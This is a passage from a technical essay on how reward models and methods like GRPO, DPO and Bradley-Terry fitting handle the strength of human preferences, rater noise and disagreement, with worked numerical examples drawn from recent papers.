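Some training methods discard part of the information about sizes after the reward model has produced it. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

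$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change any $A_i$. The table shows four groups of three answers.

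| Rewards | Values after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 5, 6, 7 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 10, 20 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 100 | −0.72, −0.70, 1.41 |

The last row shows that GRPO keeps some information about relative spacing within a group, but it can't keep much about how extreme a reward is. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives a limit of $\sqrt{G-1}$ on how far any normalised value can be from zero in a group of $G$ answers. If seven of eight answers are safe and one is disastrous, the disastrous answer gets a normalised value of −2.65 whether $c$ is 1 or 1,000.

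With groups of two, GRPO keeps only the order of the answers. Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer always gets 1 and the worse one −1. The two medical answers, whose rewards differ by 3.5, would therefore get the same values as the two poems, whose rewards differ by 0.4. GRPO would discard the difference between these gaps even if the raters' disagreement had measured both accurately.

Engineers can preserve the sizes of reward differences by subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show that this makes the reward part of GRPO's objective match that of ordinary RLHF, although the penalty for moving away from the starting model still differs. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the main difference between GRPO and two of its variants.

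*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested leaving out the division on a chatbot with 8 billion parameters and a Bradley-Terry style of reward. The chatbot's win rate rose from 57 to 61 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61 to 68 percent in creative writing. According to the researchers, when all the answers in a group are about equally good, the remaining differences in reward are mostly the reward model's errors, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies them. With the division, a pair of answers with rewards of 2.00 and 2.01 would have as much influence as a pair with rewards of 0 and 5. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program marked each answer right or wrong.

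## Does inconsistency measure how much a difference matters?

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choice rates are a poor guide to preference strength. They use two comparisons as examples. In one, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly all raters pick the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two pairs similar score gaps, although the medical mistake matters far more.

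The argument depends on the difference between how easy a flaw is to see and how much it matters. Raters contradict each other when they have trouble telling which answer is better, and a trivial flaw can be as easy to spot as a fatal one. If the noise were the same for every pair, raters would be much less consistent about the trivial flaw. With a medical gap of 5 and a spelling gap of 0.05, they would pick the correct spelling only 51 percent of the time. They do much better because the two answers are otherwise the same, so whatever makes a rater like or dislike one of them on a given day applies equally to the other and cancels out, as it did for the child who immediately preferred the bicycle with a bell.

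*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about choices between two options with imperfect information. One source of information can make a person's choices less random and more confident than another, yet leave her worse off on average. Consistency and confidence depend on how often she picks the better option, while her average outcome also depends on how much is at stake in each choice. Suppose the better answer is worth 1 point more in nine pairs and 100 points more in a tenth. A rater who gets only the tenth pair wrong is right 90 percent of the time and gains 9 points, while a rater who gets the tenth pair and six others right is right only 70 percent of the time but gains 106.

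Confidence tracks the quality of choices in experiments that reward people only for being right, such as judging which of two weights is heavier. Chambers and colleagues warn against assuming that findings from such experiments apply to choices in which some mistakes matter more than others.

### What winners alone can't show

Whitfill and Slocum also prove a theorem about ordinal data, such as a dataset recording which of two responses a developer considers better for each prompt. No algorithm that uses only this dataset can pick her favourite chatbot for every preference she might have and every set of chatbots she might choose from.

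The proof uses two chatbots that give the same responses to all but two prompts. On those, one gives the better medical answer and the other writes the better poem. Two developers agree about which answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about poetry, so they prefer different chatbots. They would still label every response the same way. An algorithm that receives identical data must pick the same chatbot for both, so one developer gets the chatbot they don't prefer. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because those would be identical too.

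Such trade-offs do occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain no errors. If the developers' judgments were noisy in the way Bradley-Terry assumes, the first developer might pick the better medical answer 95 percent of the time and the better poem 73 percent of the time, and the second might have these two rates reversed. Their data would then differ, and an algorithm could work out which chatbot each of them prefers.

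Whitfill and Slocum reject this solution. Their strongest reason is the spelling example, because it would still apply if every pair had a million judgments. They also point out that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, but companies could fix that by paying for more labels. Their last reason is that when they asked raters to put a number on each preference, the numbers had fewer extreme values than the noise curve behind the Bradley-Terry formula. This is weak evidence, because that curve describes how judgments of a single pair vary, while the spread of numbers across thousands of pairs also depends on which pairs the researchers chose.

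### Asking raters for a price

Each number was a rater's willingness to pay, the most she would be happy to spend to get the better response in a pair instead of the worse one. Five raters priced over 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and reported that pricing took them 6 to 10 percent longer than picking the better response. One question asked for some common data structures in computing. The preferred response listed several, and the other consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The price for that pair was 6.34, compared with 0.13 for a pair of accurate explanations of the phrase "nuclear family".

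Whitfill and Slocum then trained a language model to minimise this quantity, averaged over the pairs:

$$(\beta h - w)^2$$

Here $w$ is the price, and $h$ measures how far training has shifted the log-odds in favour of the preferred response, as in IPO. IPO sets the same target for $h$ in every pair. With prices, the target is $w/\beta$, so the target for the question about data structures is 49 times as large as the target for the question about the nuclear family. Whitfill and Slocum call this method cardinal DPO. They also prove that RLHF would always find the developer's favourite chatbot if it had accurate prices for all pairs of responses and every dollar were worth the same to her.

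On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO predicted the raters' prices with 56 percent less squared error than DPO. But the researchers had trained cardinal DPO to minimise squared error on prices and had trained DPO only on the winners, so the test favours cardinal DPO. Even if the prices were mostly noise, cardinal DPO would learn to make predictions near the average, which would reduce its error.

Whitfill and Slocum ran a more direct test that compared whole chatbots. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred overall. DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, while cardinal DPO favours the model whose wins have the larger total price. Across 401 cases, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO got 44 right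 and DPO 16, counting both as right when the rater was indifferent. Counting wins was therefore usually enough, but the prices helped when one prompt outweighed the other two. The researchers had tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it looked promising, so cardinal DPO's advantage may be smaller in a new sample.

The results for a full-sized chatbot, trained on the real prices, are mixed:

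| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighting pairs by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighting pairs by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

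Cardinal DPO did better on the important pairs and worse on style, as its designers hoped. But most of these figures are close to chance, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for them. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, which was 0.1 here. With $\beta$ at 0.01, cardinal DPO led 65 percent to 50 percent on the first measure, and with $\beta$ at 0.25 both methods scored 34 percent.

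In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the exact size of every difference, cardinal DPO reached an average reward 50 percent higher than DPO. Accurate sizes would evidently be valuable, but getting them from people is harder.

### What a stated price measures

The raters stated prices but paid nothing, so Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier experiments in which people gave fairly similar answers with and without real money. Only one rater priced each training example, and on a small separate set the raters agreed with each other about 67 percent of the time.

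Five dollars is also worth more to some raters than to others, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's prices by their standard deviation. This treats all raters as having equally strong preferences overall, which is as arbitrary as setting every rater's noise scale to 1.

Prices also depend partly on which errors the rater can recognize. A rater who doesn't know that a drug dose is dangerous won't pay to correct it, but may pay to correct the spelling. She will also never use the answer herself, and the parent of a sick child might pay far more than she would for the right dose.

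Even a well-informed rater may not know how much a difference is worth to her. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) starts from psychological evidence that people are much better at comparing two things than at judging the size of one. Someone may have little idea what ten packets of pasta are worth to her. But once she has named a price, she knows that eleven packets must be worth more, so her answers are consistent even if the first was close to arbitrary. Consistent prices are therefore weak evidence that the amounts mean anything. Whitfill and Slocum's raters priced the difference between two responses, which may be easier than pricing one response alone, but they still had to turn that difference into a number.

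People can even rank two options differently when they price them than when they choose between them. In a well-known example discussed in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), most people choose a 94 percent chance of 4.75 dollars over a 19 percent chance of 23.50 dollars, yet put a higher price on the second gamble. Shubatt and Yang attribute this to the difficulty of comparing a long shot with a sure amount of money. When people are unsure, their prices drift towards the middle of the range on offer, which for the long shot is well above its average payout of about 4.50 dollars. In their experiments, the overall reversal disappeared when people valued gambles by stating an equivalent chance of winning instead of an amount of money. Whitfill and Slocum's raters typed prices into an empty box and saw no range, but their prices may have drifted towards whatever they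 considered typical.

### Noise that varies from pair to pair

Some pairs are harder to judge than others. A rater reading two long answers about drug interactions will miss things that she would notice in two short ones, especially if the subject is new to her. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) allows for this by giving each prompt its own noise scale in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the choice rate depends on the gap divided by that scale. The table shows what happens when an engineer ignores the difference in noise and sets both scales to 1.

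| Flaw in the worse answer | True gap | Noise scale | Raters who pick the better answer | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake in a short answer | 1 | 0.25 | 98% | 4 |
| Wrong dose in a long technical answer | 8 | 4 | 88% | 2 |

The dose matters eight times as much as the spelling, but the engineer concludes that it matters half as much. With $\beta$ at 1, RLHF would multiply the odds of the correct spelling by about 55 and those of the correct dose by about 7. With the true gaps, the factors would be about 2.7 and 3,000. Hiring more raters wouldn't correct the error, because it would only make the estimates of 98 and 88 percent more precise.

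The engineer could separate the gap from the noise if she knew how often one answer beats the other by at least a known amount. Suppose raters judge the correct dose better 88 percent of the time, and at least 4 points better 73 percent of the time. Requiring a 4-point margin lowers the log-odds from 2 to 1, so the noise scale is 4 points and the gap is 8. Khorasani and colleagues prove a general condition for when known margins determine the noise scale, and show that one comparison is never enough.

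Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, and a rating of "slightly better" doesn't correspond to a known number of points. They therefore train a small network to predict a noise scale from each prompt, and caution that its predictions may not match the raters' real noise. Chatbots trained with the most developed version of their method beat those trained with DPO in 65 to 68 percent of comparisons, as judged by a reward model. But that version also uses the raters' stated preference strength and adjusts for the length of answers, so the noise scale may account for only part of the improvement.

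Shubatt and Yang have good evidence that noise varies between pairs, because in one experiment they knew the true value of every option. Participants chose phone plans for an imaginary customer, and one plan was always cheaper overall. Sometimes it was cheaper, or nearly so, on every fee, and sometimes a low monthly fee came with expensive data. When participants saw the same choice again, they changed their answer about 5 percent of the time in the easiest cases and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were hardest. This pattern remained when Shubatt and Yang controlled for how much money the better plan saved.

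Their model explains why a spelling mistake is easy to reject. Like He and Natenzon, they divide the utility gap by a distance between the options, which they calculate by adding up the sizes of the differences on each feature. If two answers differ only in spelling, and the mistake costs 0.1 points, the gap and the distance are both 0.1 and the ratio is 1, the highest possible. If one answer is 10 points better on accuracy but 6 points worse on clarity, the gap is 4, the distance is 16 and the ratio is 0.25. Raters will disagree more about the second pair, although its gap is 40 times as large.

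*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in people's answers to repeated scenarios. Participants changed their answers more often when a scenario was difficult. They also disagreed more with each other about the scenarios on which their own answers were less stable. A scenario may be difficult simply because its options are almost equally good, so this evidence is less clear than the evidence from the phone plans.

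### When choice rates do track strength

A defender of Bradley-Terry can accept all this and reply that the noise only has to be similar across the pairs in question. Gambles are a fair test because they differ only in the amounts of money and the chances of winning them. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) analysed 68,448 choices between a safer and a riskier option, made by people who had also stated the value that would make the two options equally good. If choice rates reflect preference strength, more people should choose the safer option the further it exceeds the average stated value. When the researchers sorted the choices into 40 groups by this distance, the share of people choosing the safer option rose with it, with a correlation of 0.90.

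O'Donoghue and colleagues studied choices from 84 sets, each built around one valuation question. They found that choices and stated values implied different average preferences in 77 or 82 percent of the sets, depending on the statistical method. Choices made people look more cautious than stated values did in about half the sets and less cautious in the rest. Choices varied about twice as much as stated values, which suggests that stated values are the more precise measure, though the researchers suspect that the framing of a question can bias both.

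There is less evidence for chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 74 percent of the cases first marked "much better" and 59 percent of those marked "slightly better". Consistency rose with the stated strength of the preference, as the defender would expect, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a strong relationship would leave some doubt, because a rater who ticks "much better" may only mean that she is sure.

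Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether agreement between raters is useful in training. They used the four judgments of each MultiPref pair to train a reward model to give larger reward gaps to pairs with more agreement. It scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2 than with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so agreement evidently contains information that a single winner leaves out. But the benchmark checks only whether a reward model prefers the right answers, so a model could do well on it while penalizing a misspelt word as much as a wrong dose.

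## What does disagreement between people measure?

Choice rates pooled from many people also depend on how those people differ. Suppose 100 people each compare answers A and B once, and 70 pick A. At least three situations could produce this split.

When raters disagree, as with the poems that split them 60 to 40, everyone may lean slightly towards A, or people may be split into two groups with firm opposite views. The question may also be ambiguous. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent, which could mean 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Raters may all want the answer that fits what the user meant, but guess differently about what that was.

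The table gives possible utilities for each situation, in units of the Bradley-Terry noise scale. In every row, 70 percent of raters pick A.

| Situation | Utilities | Average lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | A is worth 0.85 more to everyone | 0.85 |
| Two camps that care equally | A is worth 5 more to 70 people, B is worth 5 more to 30 | 2 |
| Two camps, and the smaller one cares more | A is worth 5 more to 70 people, B is worth 20 more to 30 | −2.5 |
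| Ambiguous question, and raters guess well | The fitting answer is worth 6 more, and A fits 70% of users | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous question, and raters guess badly | The fitting answer is worth 6 more, and A fits 40% of users | −1.2 |

The Bradley-Terry model gives a score gap of 0.85 between A and B in every case. Hiring more raters doesn't help. When the question is ambiguous, it only improves the estimate of how raters guess. An answer that mentions both dates might be better than either A or B.

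*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous choices between two options can't separate different meanings of disagreement, whatever the statistical method. It considers collecting richer data by asking the same rater again or letting raters abstain. If raters didn't remember their first answers, asking twice would reveal when they lean only slightly toward one option, because people who pick A seven times in ten repeat their answer only 58 percent of the time. But it wouldn't distinguish two camps with different preferences from raters interpreting an ambiguous question differently, if each rater understood the question the same way both times. Telling these apart would require asking raters what they thought the question meant.

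### When the vote share shows average strength

In the derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula by Sun and colleagues, raters never waver, but each adds a personal bias $b$ to a response's shared utility $r$. A rater picks A if $b_B - b_A$ is smaller than $r_A - r_B$. Sun and colleagues assume that this difference in bias varies from rater to rater according to a particular curve, the logistic:

$$P(b_B - b_A \leq t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

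Putting $r_A - r_B$ in place of $t$ gives the share of raters who pick A, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. If 70 percent pick A, the shared gap is 0.85, which is also the average of everyone's personal gaps because the biases cancel out. Half the raters have personal gaps between about −0.25 and 1.95. Even though each person is consistent, we can infer the average strength of preference from the vote share because people's tastes vary by a known amount.

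This only works if people's tastes vary by the same amount for every pair. If they vary four times as much for two answers about abortion, a 70 percent share implies an average gap of 3.4. If they vary a quarter as much for two spellings of a word, the same share implies a gap of 0.21. The shape of the variation matters too. The logistic curve has a single peak, with most people's preferences near it, but two firm camps would produce two peaks.

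Real raters are inconsistent themselves and also disagree with each other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a group of raters may not follow the Bradley-Terry model even if each rater does. Suppose half the raters put A 2 units above B and B 2 units above C, while the other half are indifferent between all three. A then beats B 69 percent of the time, and B beats C equally often. From these rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 83 percent of the time, but the true figure is 74 percent.

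### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's ratings but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions she received. In its main example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users are well off. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but poorer students need the information badly. Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80 percent of users worse off by 1 point each and the rest better off by 20 points each. The average user gains 3.2 points, yet 80 percent of users vote against mentioning it.

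Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average win rate against the others. With more than two responses, this isn't the same as a simple majority vote.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley-Terry rewards fit the data as well as possible, every response $y$ satisfies this equation, where the sums run over the other responses $z$:

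$$\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_y - r_z)}} = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the rewards predict for $y$, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. A response with a higher reward has higher predicted win rates, so it must also have a higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a freely adjustable reward for each response, so a real reward model may not rank responses exactly by Borda count.

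Shirali and colleagues show how Borda count can differ from average utility, using an example in which three equally common types of reader compare summaries. The table gives each type's utilities and the resulting win rates, assuming that readers always choose the summary with higher utility to them and that ties go either way equally often.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for readers who love long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
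| Utility for readers who love short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for readers who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 42% | 67% | 42% |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest reward. With $\beta$ at 1, RLHF would double the odds of the medium summary against either of the others. The Bradley-Terry model fits these win rates perfectly, so an engineer who checked the fit would see nothing wrong.

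If the readers are inconsistent in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the medium summary's Borda count falls to 50.3 percent, and the others rise to 49.8 percent. The readers with the mildest preferences contradict themselves most often, so their votes partly cancel out and readers with stronger preferences have more influence on the result.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a general limit on how much average utility can be lost by choosing the Borda winner. If everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, the best response's average utility is at most 1.17 times the Borda winner's at a noise scale of 1, and at most 25 times at a noise scale of 0.1. When raters are very noisy, their chance of picking a response rises almost in proportion to how strongly they prefer it, so averaging their votes nearly averages their utilities. Very consistent raters vote the same way whether they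 care a little or a lot. Halpern and colleagues report a matching result that the worst-case ratio grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

Borda count can be a reasonable goal in itself. Halpern and colleagues say it favours compromises that no group strongly objects to, although critics complain that it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging utilities also assumes that 4 points mean the same to one reader as to another, which we can't tell from their choices.

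But a Borda ranking can depend on which responses the engineer happens to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of user. One type gives three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. If the third response makes up 2 percent of those sampled for comparison, DPO ranks the second response above the first. If it makes up 4 percent, DPO ranks the first above the second, though nobody's preferences have changed. The researchers also estimated utilities from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion polls. For a fifth of the questions, sampling the options at different rates could have changed the Borda ranking.

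### Can anyone recover the average?

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This assumption is looser than Sun and colleagues', because the deviations have to produce a logistic curve only for the sizes of the gaps to be right, not for the order.

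Without such an assumption, no algorithm can reliably find even the order of the options' average utilities from anonymous comparisons. In the two-camp rows of the first table, the votes are identical whether the smaller camp prefers its option by 5 or by 20, but A is better on average in one case and B in the other. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem remains when individual raters answer inconsistently, as long as nobody records who gave which answer.

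They also show that the average can be recovered if one rater of each type judges every pair and each type's choices vary as Bradley-Terry assumes. Suppose one type prefers A by 2 and the other prefers B by 1. Both pick A 23.7 percent of the time, and both pick B 8.7 percent of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these figures is 1, the sum of the two gaps, 2 and −1. Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap, 0.5.

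This method learns only from the pairs on which the types happen to agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of the same general form as DPO's must discard the other pairs to find the right chatbot reliably. But the types agree occasionally only because raters are inconsistent. If neither type ever wavered, they would never agree about this pair, and the method would learn nothing from it.

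### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one score. One version outputs an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and predicts choices with this formula, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

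This is a form of Thurstone's general law that replaces one person's changing impressions with differences between people. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and gives each a probability.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation where most responses had the same value for everyone, between 0 and 0.8, and the rest were worth a lot to half the people and nothing to the others. A response worth 1.8 to half the people wins about half its comparisons with ordinary responses, whether they are good or bad. A response worth the same to everyone would beat the bad ones and lose to the good ones. This difference lets the model infer which responses divide people, and it did so in the simulation.

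They then used HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The reward model had no information about which question each rater had answered. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. With the average-and-deviation version, the share was 89 percent for the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone and 53 percent for both together. The lower share for the combined data showed that the method had detected the mix of two goals.

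This information can help with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of jailbreaks. The version with evenly spaced scores did so for 32 percent when answers were compared by their average scores, but for only 13 percent when they were compared by the 1st percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. The improvement came from avoiding answers that some raters would hate, which makes sense for preventing harm but not for choosing poems.

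Zhang and colleagues found it harder to predict which ordinary chatbot responses would divide people. They scored reward models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, standard Bradley-Terry models scored slightly below 0.5, even when trained on every rater's label. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method scored 0.55. A version modified to use how strongly raters said they preferred a response, and to allow for raters giving similar scores to similar responses, scored 0.62. So a reward model may not learn smaller score gaps for pairs of responses that divide people, even when its training data include the disagreement.

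### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and raters could be divided over a pair of responses for more than one reason. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of the divided pairs they examined in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database program), one response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Formatting played a part in 20 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 32 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and response errors played a part in 14 and 24 percent. Disagreement over a response with an error doesn't always mean that a rater was careless, because some errors are hard to spot and people disagree about how much they matter.

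These categories don't show how strongly people held their views, since someone may prefer bullet points only slightly, but the ratings give some idea. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters strongly preferred opposite responses. That is about 28 percent of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 63 percent of those in HelpSteer2. The figures for the two datasets aren't directly comparable, because MultiPref raters said whether their preference was significant, while Zhang and colleagues inferred strength in HelpSteer2 from separate scores. But both datasets seem to contain a mixture of strong and mild disagreements.

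*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers evidence from a different task, sorting texts into categories, that some disagreement comes from ambiguity. Language models disagreed with each other much more about texts that had also divided people. The paper attributes much of this overlap to unclear texts or instructions, though models trained on human writing may also have learned people's differences of opinion. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that ambiguity and group differences can occur together, since people from different groups may systematically read the same ambiguous text differently.

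Raters may also think that both answers are fine. In the *Hidden Consensus* study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses and three judges, who could accept as many responses as they liked. They accepted more than one response in 70 percent of cases. For 79 percent of prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two or more judges. If the judges had been forced to choose one response, the data would have shown a winner but not the support for the others.

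The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of shared cultural views than it looks, because the participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. Even if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, one response with majority support treated a village proverb as a gentle invitation, while the response with the most support gave practical advice.

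### What are the raters for?

Even if developers knew exactly why 70 people picked A and 30 picked B, they would still have to decide how to respond. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the decision depends on why they asked the raters. Raters may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider, provide evidence, or have authority to decide how the chatbot should behave.

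OpenAI's InstructGPT is his main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. If raters split 70 to 30 in such a project, the designer can say which side is right, because only the designer's average utility matters.

Raters who provide evidence may be telling the designer about a fact or about what a community thinks. When they disagree about a fact, such as a safe dose of a drug, some of them are mistaken. If each rater is right 70 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority of 11 raters will be right about 92 percent of the time. But if 100 raters split 70/30 and the 30 dissenters include all the pharmacists, the designer should probably listen to the dissenters instead. When the question is whether a community finds a joke offensive, the 70/30 split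 is the answer, so Coyne recommends keeping the percentage.

Raters with authority resemble a small legislature, in that their votes count because they represent the public, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne thinks that majority rule may be a fair way to settle their disagreements, but that protecting minorities may require another method. Removing raters from such a group for disagreeing with the designer or with each other would make no sense.

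Raters who know that their answers will affect a decision may also vote strategically. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can benefit under Borda count from misreporting their preferences. In the summary example, readers who love long summaries could falsely pick short over medium, and those who love short ones could falsely pick long over medium. If both groups did this, the medium summary's Borda count would fall from 67 to 33 percent, and each group's favourite would rise to 58 percent.

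Many projects never make the raters' role clear. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is an exception, since it told 3,603 raters in five countries to rely only on their own opinions. InstructGPT's instructions asked contractors to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a contractor could apply the company's standard, her own or the public's. Contractors who choose different standards may disagree even when they see the responses the same way, and the standard each one used becomes another piece of hidden context.

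Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for different qualities. A company could decide the chatbot's tone itself, ask qualified people about drug doses, survey the public about offensiveness, and let a representative group decide how to handle political controversies. The company would still have to decide how much each rating should count when they conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the same question of whose judgment should settle it.

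## Can hesitation or degree of agreement show preference strength directly?

A vote of 70 to 30 doesn't show how strongly any rater felt. But companies can also log how long each rater took, count how many others agreed with her, or let her answer "slightly better" or "about the same". Any of these might show the strength of her preference more directly than her choice does.

### How long a choice takes

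People take longer to decide when two options are close. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites strong evidence for this, from tasks as different as judging which of two numbers is larger and choosing a favourite colour.

Psychologists often explain it with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. A rater comparing answers A and B gathers evidence bit by bit in a running tally that starts at zero. The tally moves towards A at an average speed equal to the utility gap $v = r_A - r_B$, or towards B if the gap is negative, while random noise pushes it back and forth. She picks A when the tally reaches a boundary at $a$, and B when it reaches $-a$. A cautious rater has a higher boundary, so she takes longer and contradicts herself less.

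$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a noise scale of $1/(2a)$. If the chance of picking A is $p$, the tally finishes at $a(2p-1)$ on average. The noise averages out to zero, so this must equal the gap $v$ multiplied by the mean time. The first formula makes $2p-1$ equal to $\tanh(av)$, so dividing by $v$ gives the second formula.

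The table is for a boundary of 1. The last two columns give the approximate number of comparisons that an analyst who knows the boundary would need for a typical error of 10 percent of the gap.

| Utility gap | How often the better answer wins | Mean time | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 510 | 430 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
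| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 350 | 52 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 4,700 | 25 |

As the gap grows from 2 to 4, the choice rate rises by less than 2 percentage points, but the mean response time halves. Response times help most when choices are nearly unanimous and add little for close pairs, where choices already vary.

Response times could reveal the sizes of preference gaps even if a rater never contradicted herself. Without noise, the tally would reach the boundary after exactly $a/v$, so she would take twice as long over a gap of 1 as over a gap of 2. Her times would therefore show how the gaps compare, provided that her boundary stayed the same, while her choices would show only the order of the answers.

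Response times can also separate caution from strong preference. Of the two raters who pick the more accurate answer 73 and 95 percent of the time, the second should take about two thirds as long as the first if she is equally cautious but cares three times as much, and nearly six times as long if she cares equally but is three times as cautious. Some ambiguity remains, because doubling a rater's gap, her boundary and the noise in her tally all together would leave both her choices and her times unchanged.

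### Replacing assumptions about noise

The drift-diffusion model makes detailed assumptions about how people decide. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ask how much an analyst can learn with fewer assumptions. They first show that without any assumption about noise, choice rates don't even reveal which option a person prefers. Suppose a rater's impression of A is 1 point better than her impression of B on 70 percent of occasions and 5 points worse on the other 30 percent. She usually picks A, although B is 0.8 points better on average. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers A, and couldn't check the assumption because nobody observes the impressions.

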